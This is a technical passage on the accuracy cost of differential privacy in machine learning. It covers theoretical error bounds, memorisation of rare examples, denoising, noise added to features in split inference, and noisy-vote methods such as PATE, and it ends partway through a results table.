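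Training a model can be as hard as publishing an average. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, worked out the cost for convex problems, such as logistic regression, in which every local minimum of the loss is also a global one. They assume that the d parameters lie in a convex set of diameter 1, and that moving the parameters by some distance changes each record's loss by at most that distance. Excess risk is the amount by which the private model's average loss on the training data exceeds the lowest possible. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the best excess risk that a private algorithm can guarantee is:

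| Type of loss | With δ = 0 | With δ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | d/(εn) | √d/(εn) |
| Strongly convex | d²/(ε²n²) | d/(ε²n²) |

A strongly convex loss curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. One example is half the squared distance between the parameters θ and a record v, ½‖θ − v‖². Averaged over the records, this loss is smallest when θ is their mean, and the excess risk is half the squared error of θ as an estimate of that mean. A private learner that did better than the rates in the table would therefore estimate the mean more accurately than the lower bounds allow. Bassily and colleagues showed that noisy gradient descent achieves the table's rates for δ > 0, using n² steps with one random record per step.

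With 100,000 records and ε = 1, the convex rate is 0.0003 for 768 parameters and 0.32 for a billion, on a scale where the largest possible excess risk is 1. The second figure does not predict the loss for large neural networks, because they are not convex and their data are not the worst possible. A later section gives the measured losses. Both rates are for excess risk on the training data. Bassily and colleagues also derived bounds for new data, but these are tight only in some ranges.

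Cai, Wang and Zhang (2021), in *The cost of privacy*, measured error against the population instead. They assume independent draws from a population whose coordinates have light tails and a mean within a known range, with ε below 1 and δ somewhat below 1/n. When each coordinate has a variance of about 1, the best achievable squared error for the mean is

d/n + d²/(n²ε²),

again up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here d/n is the sampling error and the rest is the cost of privacy, which dominates when n is below d/ε². The rate for linear regression has the same form, provided that the features and coefficients are bounded and no feature is nearly a combination of the others.

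### Rare examples

All these losses shrink as the dataset grows. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman described a loss that may not. It arises in long-tailed data, where a few kinds of example are common and many are rare, like unusual species in a collection of bird photographs. Feldman says a learner memorises an example's label if it predicts the label after training on that example but would be unlikely to do so if trained without it.

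A kind of bird that appears once in the training data may make up about 1/n of the population, in which case it will probably appear again, or it may be so rare that it never does. Its label may also be wrong. *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorisation, notes that mislabelled examples and useful ones from rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training. When the data has a long tail, enough of these single examples are useful that the most accurate learner fits all of them, including the mislabelled ones. Feldman proved that each one a learner gets wrong adds to its expected error, by an amount of order 1/n for long-tailed data.

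Differential privacy directly limits this kind of memorisation. Suppose a model trained without the example would guess its label 0.1% of the time, as with 1,000 equally likely labels. By the trade-off curve for μ = 1, a model trained with the example can be right at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.001) + 1) = 1.8%

of the time. If k training examples are of the same kind, kμ takes the place of μ, so the limit rises to 14% for two examples, 46% for three and 97% for five.

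For example, suppose a tenth of the population is made up of 1,000 rare kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the training set has 10,000 examples. About 37% of the rare kinds will appear exactly once. If one example is enough to recognise a kind, a learner that memorises will label all of these correctly, while a private learner with μ = 1 will miss nearly all of them. Those misses lower overall accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and kinds that appear two or three times bring the loss above 5 points. More data would help with these 1,000 kinds, but in a long-tailed population it would also include still rarer kinds for the first time.

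*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later proof that learners must memorise single examples that share no pattern with the rest, but finds it unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. For example, if a rare bird resembles common ones, a model may label it correctly without memorising it. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features, which would make suppressing them more harmful to accuracy. In either case, the loss falls mainly on rare groups, and a later section covers the measurements.

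### How the price varies with the task

Recent theory studies particular learning problems, and the accuracy lost to privacy differs greatly among them. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies two tasks in which a "language" is a set of strings. The learner has a list of possible languages and n random strings from an unknown source. In identification, it must pick a language that fits the source about as well as any other on the list. In generation, it must produce a valid string that is not among the n it saw.

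Privacy does not slow the rate at which identification errors fall as n grows, for any fixed ε and for δ no smaller than a power of 1/n. The learner has to detect that one language fits better than another by some small margin η. Ignoring constants, sampling error causes the wrong choice with probability about e^(−nη²). Reversing the choice would require changing about nη records, so privacy adds a failure probability of about e^(−εnη). This added probability is smaller than the one from sampling error once ε exceeds η, and η can shrink as n grows.

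Generation depends on whether particular strings appear at all. A string with frequency p is missing from the sample with probability about e^(−np). Hiding it takes about np changes to the sample, so the probability of failure due to privacy is about e^(−εnp), which is larger when ε is below 1. With δ = 0, ε = 0.1 can therefore require about ten times as much data. The loss with δ = 0 is worse for some pairs of languages, where the learner's errors no longer fall exponentially unless it has public information about where to look for evidence against a wrong language. A positive δ restores the exponential rate if ln(1/δ) grows more slowly than n. Li and colleagues ignore computing time and do not model neural networks, so their results concern the information in the data and don't show what a chatbot can learn.

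In *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025) analyse a small two-layer network. Each input has a patch with a useful signal, such as a car's wheel, and a patch of irrelevant background. Let R be the strength of the signal relative to the background. Up to logarithmic factors, the network learns the signal under noisy gradient descent if R^q · n and R · nε are both at least 1, where q > 2 describes the network's activation function. They conclude that private learning needs a clearer signal than ordinary training, which would help explain why features learned from public data are so useful.

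However, their formula suggests that the extra requirement seldom matters. If R is just large enough to meet the condition without ε, it fails the condition with ε only when ε is below n^(1/q − 1). For q = 3 and n = 1,000, that is 0.01, much stricter than the targets developers normally choose. The analysis also leaves out clipping.

For LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, the accuracy loss depends on where the noise is added. *Privacy-Accuracy Trade-offs in High-Dimensional LASSO under Perturbation Mechanisms* (Sakata and Tanzawa, 2026) assumes random Gaussian features and lets the numbers of records and coefficients grow in proportion. Adding noise of variance σ² to each fitted coefficient raises the expected squared prediction error by σ² in the paper's units. It also makes the zero coefficients non-zero. Adding a random term to the loss before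 fitting can preserve the zeros, but too much of it makes the fit unstable and more sensitive to single records. A stronger penalty on large coefficients can make the fit more stable and so improve privacy. The paper measures privacy by an average over typical datasets, which is weaker than differential privacy and could hide a large leak about someone with an unusual record.

### Winning accuracy back by denoising

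Denoising can recover some of the lost accuracy without spending any privacy budget. Balle and Wang tried two standard methods from statistics. The James–Stein estimator replaces the noisy vector ŷ with

ỹ = (1 − (d − 2)σ²/‖ŷ‖²) · ŷ.

For three or more coordinates, its expected squared error is lower than that of ŷ, whatever the true vector is. Noise makes a vector longer on average, and the formula shrinks it by roughly the share of its squared length that comes from noise. If the true vector is f, the squared error falls from dσ² to about

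dσ² · ‖f‖²/(‖f‖² + dσ²).

In the example with 768 coordinates, 1,000 records and μ = 1, shrinking reduces the squared error by 1% if the true average has length 0.5, by 23% if the length is 0.1, and by 77% if it is 0.03. The gain is large only when the signal is small compared with the noise. Shrinking leaves the vector's direction unchanged, so it does not help a search engine that compares vectors by direction.

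Soft thresholding suits results in which most coordinates are zero or nearly so. It moves every coordinate towards zero by a fixed amount λ and sets those smaller than λ to zero:

ỹⱼ = sign(ŷⱼ) · max(0, |ŷⱼ| − λ), with λ = σ√(2 ln d).

Noise alone rarely exceeds this λ in any of the d coordinates, so denoising restores nearly all the true zeros. If s coordinates are non-zero, a classical bound by David Donoho and Iain Johnstone limits the expected squared error to (2 ln d + 1)(s + 1)σ². For a million coordinates of which 100 are non-zero, that is about 2,900σ², compared with 1,000,000σ² without denoising. However, denoising introduces bias, because it also shrinks large values by λ and sets small true values to zero.

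Balle and Wang tested both methods on averages of 500 synthetic vectors at δ = 10⁻⁴. At ε = 0.01, denoising sometimes reduced the error by orders of magnitude, but with 1,000 coordinates, publishing all zeros would have been about as accurate. In that case σ is about 11 while the true values are typically around 1, so James–Stein shrinks the vector almost to zero. In a separate test on histograms with many empty bins, soft thresholding did better than James–Stein. At ε = 1, plain Laplace noise beat even the denoised Gaussian, because one person can change at most two bins.

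Their test on real data used a map of taxi pick-ups and drop-offs at 3,784 road junctions in Manhattan, for single hours of 24 September 2014. The privacy unit was a cab's activity within the hour. They assumed at most five trips per cab, which a data holder could enforce by discarding any extra trips, and used a sensitivity of 5 with δ = 10⁻⁶. At ε = 1, the exact condition gives noise with a standard deviation of about 21 at every junction.

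Traffic at one junction resembles traffic at the next, and the road network is public. Balle and Wang therefore also applied soft thresholding to a transformed version of the map, which describes differences between parts of the network, and tried a smoothing method called trend filtering. Both made the city's traffic pattern visible again. Trend filtering did better, but it has a setting that needs tuning. Denoising reduced the mean squared error by orders of magnitude when ε was tiny and by a small factor when ε was moderate. Above ε = 5, soft thresholding did slightly worse than no denoising, because its bias added more error than the small amount of noise did. The guarantee covers only one map. Publishing all 24 hourly maps for a day with the same total protection for each cab would require adding √24, or 4.9, times as much noise to each map.

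### When structure beats the worst case

Denoising helped with the taxi map because the true map was simple compared with its 3,784 coordinates. Sparsity helps estimation for the same reason. Cai and colleagues showed that if only s of the d coordinates of a mean or a regression are non-zero, the error depends on s ln d instead of d, up to logarithmic factors. With ten non-zero coordinates out of a million, s ln d is about 138.

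Suppose public data show that vectors like the hospital's, with 768 coordinates, lie close to a particular 20-dimensional subspace. Projecting the hospital's noisy average onto that subspace removes the noise in the other 748 directions. The remaining noise is 6.2 times shorter, and the break-even point at μ = 1 drops from 3,072 patients to 80. The projection also removes any part of the true average outside the subspace, so a badly chosen subspace causes a bias that more patients will not remove.

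These results are consistent with the lower bounds, which state that every private algorithm is inaccurate on some dataset. An algorithm may still be accurate on the datasets that people actually have. The fingerprinting proof needs about n² attributes that vary independently, so it does not apply to vectors confined to 20 dimensions. James–Stein shrinkage is also consistent with the bounds on unstructured data. In the hard datasets that Bassily and colleagues use, the true average is roughly as long as the noise vector, so shrinking about halves the squared error, and the bounds do not rule out constant-factor improvements like this.

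If the hospital looks for the subspace in its patients' records, however, the search is another release and needs its own noise. Sakata and Tanzawa make the same point about choosing the non-zero coefficients first and then adding noise only to those. Thresholding the noisy result needs no extra noise, but it cannot distinguish a small true value from noise. If three patients in the hospital have a rare condition, their contribution to the average will probably fall below λ, and the published figure will be zero.

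## What happens when the noise is added to features?

In the hospital example, averaging over many patients meant that a little noise was enough to protect each one. When one person's feature vector leaves their device, there are no other vectors to average it with, so the noise has to hide the whole vector. At common privacy targets, the noise is many times longer than the vector.

### What an unprotected activation reveals

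Devices often send features to a server because the rest of the model is too large to run locally. In split inference, the device runs the first few layers and sends the resulting activations (the vectors passed between layers) to a server, which runs most of the remaining layers. Split learning trains a model in the same way, with the server sending gradients back. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a basic version, where the client also sends its labels, from a U-shaped one, where the client keeps the labels and the last layers, which doubles the traffic. In a language model, the labels are the training text shifted by one token, so a client that sends them reveals the text to the server.

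Activations can reveal the input. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, split the language model Mistral 7B between a local computer and a cloud server, then trained a small network to guess each token from its activation. The network guessed 59% of tokens correctly with two layers on the local side, and 35% with eight. Uniform random guessing would get 0.003%. The attack used only about 880 training examples and ignored neighbouring tokens, so a better one would probably recover more. Each extra local layer adds only about 3 milliseconds, compared with roughly 100 for the network round trip, but extra layers do not guarantee privacy. Cunningham also assumes that the server does not have the local layers' weights, so if the model is public, someone must first fine-tune those layers in private.

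### The cost of hiding one vector

Suppose a device scales its feature vector to length 1 and adds Gaussian noise before sending it. This is local privacy, where any two possible inputs are neighbours, so the sensitivity is Δ = 2. A lenient target of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ ≈ 1.67, which requires noise with σ = 2/1.67 ≈ 1.2 in each coordinate. A BERT vector has 768 coordinates, so the noise has a length of about √768 × 1.2 ≈ 33, compared with 1 for the signal.

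A classifier may still work, because it does not need the whole vector. A linear classifier with two classes uses only the vector's component along one direction, and the noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of 1.2, however many coordinates the vector has. If the two classes lie at +1 and −1 along that direction, the classifier is right with probability Φ(1/1.2), or about 80%.

The privacy guarantee makes it hard to tell two inputs apart, for the intended model as much as for an attacker. With Gaussian noise and two equally common classes, no classifier can exceed an accuracy of Φ(μ/2), which is 55% at ε = 1. Reaching 90% requires a μ of at least 2.56, or an ε of about 14. Accuracy is usually below this limit because real classes are seldom at opposite ends of the space. If their centres are 0.5 apart and the vectors vary little within each class, accuracy at ε = 8 drops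 to about 58%.

Generating text is harder still because the device sends a new activation for every token of the answer, and each one depends on the user's prompt. To keep the total μ for the prompt at 1.67 over a 200-token answer, the device would have to add about 14 (√200) times as much noise to each vector, for a σ of about 17.

### Two early methods for text

*DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) adds calibrated Gaussian noise to BERT's text embeddings, both for fine-tuning and for later queries. BERT represents a text as a matrix with one row per token. The method scales the whole matrix to a fixed length C, so the sensitivity is 2C for any two texts. The privacy unit is strong because it covers an entire sequence of tokens. A matrix for 128 tokens has 98,304 entries, so at C = 1 and ε = 8 the noise would be about 376 times as long as the signal. Pooling the rows into a single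 vector before adding the noise reduces that ratio to 33.

They also asked whether the noise should be equal in all directions. Their matrix Gaussian mechanism extends Balle and Wang's exact condition to noise that varies between rows and columns. They found that the condition constrains only the direction with the least noise, since two texts might differ in that direction. Extra noise in other directions doesn't improve the privacy guarantee, which suggests that equal noise is the best choice unless the developer knows more about the task.

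According to Du and colleagues, accuracy on three language tasks was close to accuracy without noise, and up to 7.7 percentage points higher than with DP-SGD at a similar privacy level. Training took about a third of the time and memory that DP-SGD needed. The noise also lowered the success rate of attacks that recover text from embeddings by up to 88 percentage points. DP-SGD did not reduce the success of these attacks, because it protects only the training data.

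The comparison with DP-SGD needs care because it uses a central ε, which Du and colleagues obtained by assuming that someone shuffles the users' noisy records before the server sees them. Shuffling strengthens the guarantee by a factor that grows like √N for N users. If the server knows who sent each record, users have only the weaker local guarantee. The Φ(μ/2) limit also suggests that this local guarantee is weak, because in a task with two balanced classes, accuracy on noised queries can be near normal only if the local ε is well above 8.

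The method worked better when the noise was added in deeper layers, but this requires the user to run more of the model. When the user's device held only the first layer or so, accuracy was poor, so Du and colleagues used a weaker guarantee that covers a change to one token. If the layers before the noise change during training, each pass over the training data releases every text again, so three passes need √3 times as much noise as one.

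In *Split-and-Denoise*, Mai, Yan and colleagues (2023) used the arrangement that needs less computation, in which the user's device computes only the token embeddings. They added noise z to each token's embedding separately, drawn from a density proportional to exp(−η‖z‖) rather than a Gaussian. If two tokens' embeddings are a distance D apart, any output is at most e^(ηD) times as likely under one as under the other. The guarantee therefore protects similar words much more than very different ones. The parameter η is not comparable with ε. At η = 100, a common setting in their BERT experiments, the factor for embeddings 1 apart is e^100, which is too large to limit anything in practice. They tested privacy with attacks instead. Matching each noisy vector to the nearest token recovered fewer than 1% of tokens for BERT models at η up to 500.

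The server returns an embedding of the whole text, and the user's device denoises it with a small model that the server trained on public data. The device can do this better than the server because it has access to the noise it added. At η = 100, BERT-Base's accuracy at detecting duplicate Quora questions fell from 72.8% without noise to 66.7%. Its accuracy at judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 75.1% to 68.8%.

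Those losses may be worse than they look, because about 70% of the sentences in the grammar test are acceptable, so a program that always answered "grammatical" would do as well. A fairer measure is AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. Denoising clearly helped on the Quora pairs, where BERT-Base reached an AUC of 0.67 to 0.69 with it, while adding noise to the embeddings without denoising gave 0.51 to 0.56. But the denoising model receives both the noisy vectors and the noise, so it can work out the original input, and some of the accuracy may come from this small model on the device rather than from the server. Mai and colleagues also tried larger models, such as OPT-6.7B, and found that accuracy still needed improvement.

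### Putting the noise where the model does not look

Du and colleagues' result, which seems to rule out any gain from uneven noise, assumes that vectors may differ equally in every direction. A device can change how much they differ in each direction before it adds the noise. Suppose a classifier uses only a few directions of a 768-dimensional vector, and the part of the vector in those directions has a length of at most 0.3. The rest does not affect the answer but still counts towards the sensitivity, Δ. If the device discards it, Δ drops from 2 to 0.6, and σ at ε = 8 drops from 1.2 to 0.36.

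*Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (Ha, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) develops a gentler version of this idea. The method computes the Jacobian of a public classifier, which measures how much each output changes when each feature changes. Averaging over public examples shows which directions matter to the classifier. The device stretches its vector along those directions and shrinks it along the others, clips the result, and adds equal noise in all directions. Reversing this scaling afterwards leaves less noise in the directions that matter and more in the others.

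The device must clip each vector after stretching it. Otherwise, stretching would raise the sensitivity, and the extra noise required would cancel the benefit. The guarantee holds because the device clips every vector to the same limit, the directions come only from public data, and undoing the stretch is post-processing. Ha and colleagues also derived that the noise in each direction should be proportional to γ^(−1/3), up to a cap, where γ measures the direction's average squared effect on the outputs. A direction with a thousand times the γ of another therefore gets a tenth of the noise.

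The method was tested on images from CIFAR-10-C, an altered version of the CIFAR-10 test set, here with extreme brightness. The privacy unit was one image, which a network had reduced to 64 features. Without noise, the classifier was 83.7% accurate, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. PrivUnit2, one of the baselines, replaces a vector with a random one that is more likely to point in a similar direction.

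| Accuracy (%) at | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 7.5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 10.1 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| Laplace, reshaped | 11.0 | 16.1 | 19.9 | 24.2 |
| Exact Gaussian, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 10.5 | 12.3 | 13.2 | 14.2 |
| PrivUnit2 | 12.0 | 22.3 | 29.3 | 36.2 |
| PrivUnit2, reshaped | 14.1 | 37.5 | 49.8 | 58.4 |

Reshaping raised PrivUnit2's accuracy by about 20 points at ε = 7.5, but even at ε = 10 the best result was 25 points below the accuracy without noise. At ε = 1, every method's accuracy was close to chance. When Ha and colleagues used the directions in which the data vary most, instead of those the classifier relies on, accuracy fell back to about 10%.

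The table shows the Gaussian baseline without reshaping, and the baseline may look worse than it has to. Ha and colleagues describe a sensitivity that grows with the number of features, which happens when a method limits each feature separately rather than the length of the whole vector. If the ten classes had perpendicular unit vectors, Gaussian noise calibrated to Δ = 2 at ε = 10 would allow about 34% accuracy, close to PrivUnit2's.

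In a second test, the privacy unit was a household, and the features were 16 days of electricity use from a London smart meter. A linear model predicted the next day's average use. Without noise, its typical error was 0.07 kilowatt-hours per half-hour. At ε = 1, the error was 6.2 with Gaussian noise, 8.8 with Laplace noise and 0.54 with reshaped Laplace noise. At ε = 10, the reshaped Laplace error was 0.14, twice the error without noise. Reshaping also tailors the released vector to one task, so a different model that relied on the heavily noised directions would probably do worse than with equal noise in every direction.

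### Averaging first: private steering vectors

The noise calculation is very different when a trusted party averages many people's activations before adding the noise. One use of such averages is steering, which changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. A developer computes a vector in the model's activations that corresponds to, say, truthful answers, and adds it to the activations while the model generates text. A common way to compute the vector is to subtract the activations of a bad answer from those of a good one, and average the differences over many such pairs. If the answers come from private conversations, the average may reveal something about them.

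*Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment* (Goel et al., 2025) makes the steering vector differentially private for neighbouring datasets that differ in one or a few examples. The standard method adds calibrated Gaussian noise to the vector. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) calls the work the first rigorous use of differential privacy in editing activations, and credits it with steering models towards values such as truthfulness "without leaking private training data". The noise limits what leaks about any one example but does not eliminate it.

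Averaging makes this practical, as a rough calculation shows. Mistral 7B's activations have 4,096 coordinates. If a developer clips each difference to length 1 and averages 1,000 of them, Δ is 0.002, and at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the noise has a length of about 0.08. If the true average has length 0.5, its cosine similarity to the noisy vector is 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity falls to 0.73 at ε = 1 with 1,000 examples, and to 0.55 at ε = 8 with only 100.

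Steering every layer of Mistral 7B means releasing 32 vectors, one per layer, which multiplies the noise in each by √32 at the same total ε of 8. With 1,000 examples, the similarity in each layer is then 0.76. But the developer adds the noise only once. Because of post-processing, the noisy vectors can steer any number of answers with no further privacy loss, whereas split inference needs fresh noise for every query. The vectors also have far fewer coordinates than the billions of parameters that DP-SGD would have to add noise to. The guarantee covers the people who supplied the examples, but not the users who later talk to the model.

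### Noise without a privacy budget

Several papers on split learning add Gaussian noise to features without deriving its size from a privacy target. *Guarding the Middle* (Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan, 2026) calls its method differentially private and quotes the classical formula for Gaussian noise, but it sets the noise level by hand and reports no ε. The method adds noise to raw images, then averages the resulting activations over groups of at least three clients. The final model's accuracy was within about 2 to 2.5% of the unprotected model's.

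The missing guarantee can be estimated. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if each lies between 0 and 1, two images can be up to √3,072 ≈ 55 apart. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the level in the main experiments, μ would be about 550 for a single release. A local guarantee of ε = 8 would need a standard deviation of 33, which would make the image unrecognizable.

The noise also seems to have done little by itself against Zaland and colleagues' own attacks. They trained a network to reconstruct images from the activations and scored the reconstructions by structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. For CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet18 model, similarity was 0.95 without protection, 0.92 with noise alone and 0.55 with both noise and averaging. Averaging over a few clients may make reconstruction harder, but it does not satisfy differential privacy, and whoever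 computes the average must see the individual activations first.

In *DiffusedSplitFed*, Shiranthika and Saeedi (2026) tested clipping and Gaussian noise as a baseline for outlining structures in medical images, and they state explicitly that they did no privacy accounting. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. For photographs of skin lesions with a clipping limit of 1, overlap was 0.89 without clipping or noise, 0.76 at σ = 0.005 and 0.36 at σ = 0.3. Clipping probably caused most of the drop from 0.89 to 0.76, since the noise was so small.

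Even the noise that ruined the results would give almost no formal protection. If the clipping limit applies to the length of one image's activations, σ = 0.3 gives μ = 2/0.3 = 6.7, and an attacker choosing between two candidate images would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Training also used each image 120 times, which would raise μ to about 73. Shiranthika and Saeedi's own method replaces simple noise with a diffusion model, which adds noise to the activations and then removes much of it. With this method, reconstructions became less faithful and segmentation often stayed accurate, but Shiranthika and Saeedi claim no formal guarantee for it.

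Calibrated noise does appear in split learning. *PubSub-VFL* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers two companies that hold different features of the same customers, such as a bank and an insurer. One sends noisy embeddings to the other, which holds the labels. The paper reports that varying μ from 0.1 to 10 had minimal effects on accuracy, though training converged more slowly and needed more communication.

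The result is surprising at the strictest privacy settings. If μ = 0.1 covered everything the sender released about a customer, a classifier using only those embeddings could be at most 52% accurate on two balanced classes. But the company with the labels also has its own noise-free features, which may account for most of the accuracy. Comparing the joint model with one trained on that company's features alone would show how much the noisy embeddings contribute.

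### Bounding reconstruction instead

Because strong local privacy makes features much less useful, some researchers aim for a weaker goal. They accept that an attacker may be able to tell two known inputs apart, and try to prove that nobody can reconstruct an unknown input accurately. In *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) conclude that differential privacy is the wrong target for encodings of single records. They cite an earlier proof by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that such encodings cannot be both useful and strongly indistinguishable.

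Noise can be too weak to stop an attacker from distinguishing two known vectors but strong enough to make an unknown vector hard to reconstruct. For example, if vectors of length about 1 are spread evenly over 768 dimensions and the noise has σ = 0.1, an attacker choosing between two opposite vectors faces μ = 20 and will almost never be wrong. But an attacker reconstructing an unknown vector can reduce the squared error by only about 12% compared with guessing the population average, because the noise in each coordinate is larger than the typical signal there.

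Hwang and colleagues' bound depends on two matrices. The matrix I measures how strongly the encoding responds to a change in each direction of the input, relative to the noise. For Gaussian noise it is the average of JᵀJ/σ², where J is the encoder's Jacobian. The matrix S measures how precisely the attacker could guess each direction without seeing the encoding, from knowledge of the population. For an input x with d coordinates and any reconstruction x̂, an earlier result by Kiwan Maeng and colleagues gives

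average of ‖x̂ − x‖²/d ≥ d / (tr I + tr S),

where tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The new bound is

average of ‖x̂ − x‖²/d ≥ (1/d) · tr((I + S)⁻¹).

Suppose an input has two coordinates, each drawn from N(0,1), so S is the identity matrix. The encoder discards the second coordinate and adds noise with σ = 0.1 to the first, whose entry in I is therefore 100. The earlier bound is 2/(100 + 2), or about 0.02, which suggests that reconstruction is easy. The new bound is ½(1/101 + 1), or about 0.50. This is the true minimum error, because the attacker learns the first coordinate almost exactly and can only guess the second. A related bound covers encoders that add no noise, provided they discard the same directions for every input. It is zero if there are no such directions.

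The example also shows the main weakness of such bounds, which is that a large average error can hide the disclosure of sensitive information. If the first coordinate is a diagnosis, the attacker has learned it despite the average error of 0.50. Hwang and colleagues partly address this by extending the bounds to measures of similarity that better match human perception, such as LPIPS, which compares images using features from a neural network. All the bounds are still averages over a population, so an unusual person's record may be much easier to reconstruct. They also depend on an estimate of what the attacker already knows, which Hwang and colleagues obtained from image generators. Differential privacy needs no such estimate, and its guarantee holds for each person.

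### Noise layers for robustness

PixelDP, which Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the same mathematics to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Neighbours here are two versions of one image that differ by at most a chosen distance, and the classifier adds noise calibrated to that distance in one of its layers. Differential privacy then limits how much any such alteration can change each label's average score over many draws of the noise. If δ is ignored, no allowed alteration can change the answer when the top label's average score is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. At ε = 0.5 that factor is 2.7, so average scores of 0.75 and 0.25 would be safe. A small ε in such a system indicates resistance to tampering and does not protect the privacy of people in the images or the training data.

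## What happens when the noise is added to model outputs?

In private prediction, the operator keeps the model secret and randomises each answer. This protects the people in the training data, whereas noise on features protects the person who sends a query. Dwork and Feldman (2018) formally defined this approach in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*. A private model can need much more data than an ordinary one, but many services never publish their model, so Dwork and Feldman asked how much data it would take to protect only the answers.

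Every answer is a new release from the training data, so with Gaussian noise the total μ grows with the square root of the number of answers. The operator has to decide in advance how many answers to give and stop when the privacy budget runs out, whereas a model trained with DP-SGD can give any number of answers.

### Why one model's scores are hard to protect

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier that scores each of ten possible diagnoses, and wants to add Gaussian noise to the scores. The hospital needs an upper bound on the sensitivity Δ that holds for every dataset and every query.

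This limit is known for simple models. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) derives it for linear classifiers with a convex loss, a penalty of strength λ on large weights, and inputs of length at most 1. If the gradient of the loss is never longer than K, replacing one of n training records moves the scores by at most 2K/(nλ). K is √2 for the loss in the paper, so the limit Δ is 0.047 with 60,000 records and λ = 0.001. Releasing one answer at μ = 1 then requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.047 on each score. Keeping μ = 1 across 10,000 answers would require a standard deviation 100 times as large.

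No useful limit of this kind is known for deep networks. Their loss has many local minima, and changing one record could in principle send training to a different one. The effect is usually tiny, but differential privacy has to cover the worst case. The only safe limit comes from the range of the output. Two lists of probabilities are at most √2 apart, so μ = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.41 on numbers between 0 and 1, however many patients the hospital has. With two classes, a model fully confident in the right answer would give it 69% of the time if it answered once, and 52% of the time if the same privacy budget had to cover 100 answers.

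### The Gaussian vote

The standard solution is to train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. In PATE, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2017, these models are called teachers. The original version added Laplace noise to the vote counts, and *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) switched to Gaussian noise. For each query, the program counts the teachers' votes for each class, adds noise with standard deviation σ to every count, and publishes only the class with the highest noisy count.

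Each record belongs to one teacher, so it can change at most one vote. That lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, which moves the list of counts by √(1² + 1²) = √2. This holds for any kind of teacher, including deep networks, and gives

μ = √2/σ

for each answer. If the developer gives all of a person's records to the same teacher, the guarantee covers the whole person with no extra noise.

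With σ = 40, one answer has μ ≈ 0.035, and 1,000 answers together have μ ≈ √1,000 × 0.035 ≈ 1.12, or an ε of about 5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The noise in the difference between two vote counts has a standard deviation of √2 × 40 ≈ 57. If 250 teachers split 195 to 55, the noise reverses the 140-vote lead about 0.7% of the time. If they split 135 to 115, it reverses the 20-vote lead about 36% of the time.

Giving more answers at the same total μ requires more noise. For 100,000 answers, the developer would have to raise σ to 400, and the noise would then overturn even a unanimous vote of 250 teachers 33% of the time. Adding teachers would help because the winning answer could lead by more votes, but each teacher would then have less data to learn from.

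The shape of the noise matters when there are many classes, because any losing class could overtake the winner. At the same variance, a given losing class overcomes a lead of 6σ about once in 90,000 answers with Gaussian noise and about once in 1,850 with Laplace noise. Papernot and colleagues tested their version on 150 classes, so 149 losing classes could overtake each winner.

### Agreement makes answers cheaper

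The formula μ = √2/σ counts the same privacy loss for every answer, as if each vote were as close as possible, but most votes are not close. If 250 teachers split evenly between two classes, changing one vote raises the chance of one answer from 50% to 51.4%. If all 250 agree, changing one vote lowers the chance of their answer from 99.9995% to 99.9994%, so an attacker learns almost nothing about that vote.

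Papernot and colleagues worked out how to calculate each answer's privacy loss from the actual votes. They also added a check before each answer. The program adds separate, larger noise to the highest vote count and gives no answer if the result is below a threshold, typically 60% to 80% of the number of teachers. The check uses some of the privacy budget on every query but avoids the votes that would use the most. Those votes are also the most likely to give a wrong answer, so skipping them improves accuracy as well as privacy.

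Basing the privacy analysis on the actual votes can give a much smaller ε. In one experiment, 5,000 teacher models received 12,000 queries and answered 10,762, with σ = 100 for the votes and σ = 500 for the checks. An analysis that ignored the votes would give a total privacy loss of μ = 1.48, or ε = 9.0 at δ = 10⁻⁸. The analysis based on the votes gave ε = 2.03.

This lower figure depends on the private data, so it can reveal something about them. To publish it safely, the developer must add noise to it. Papernot and colleagues found that this noise raises the reported privacy loss by less than 50%. The answers that add little privacy loss come mostly from typical inputs. The teachers' predictions tend to differ on unusual inputs, so users who submit them are the most likely to get no answer.

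### Turning a limited number of answers into a model

PATE avoids the limit on answers by using them to train another model. The teachers label a set of public, unlabelled examples, and a "student" model learns from those labels. The student is post-processing, so the developer can publish it or let it answer any number of queries. Papernot and colleagues reported these results, with δ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵:

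| Task | Teachers | Answers used | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
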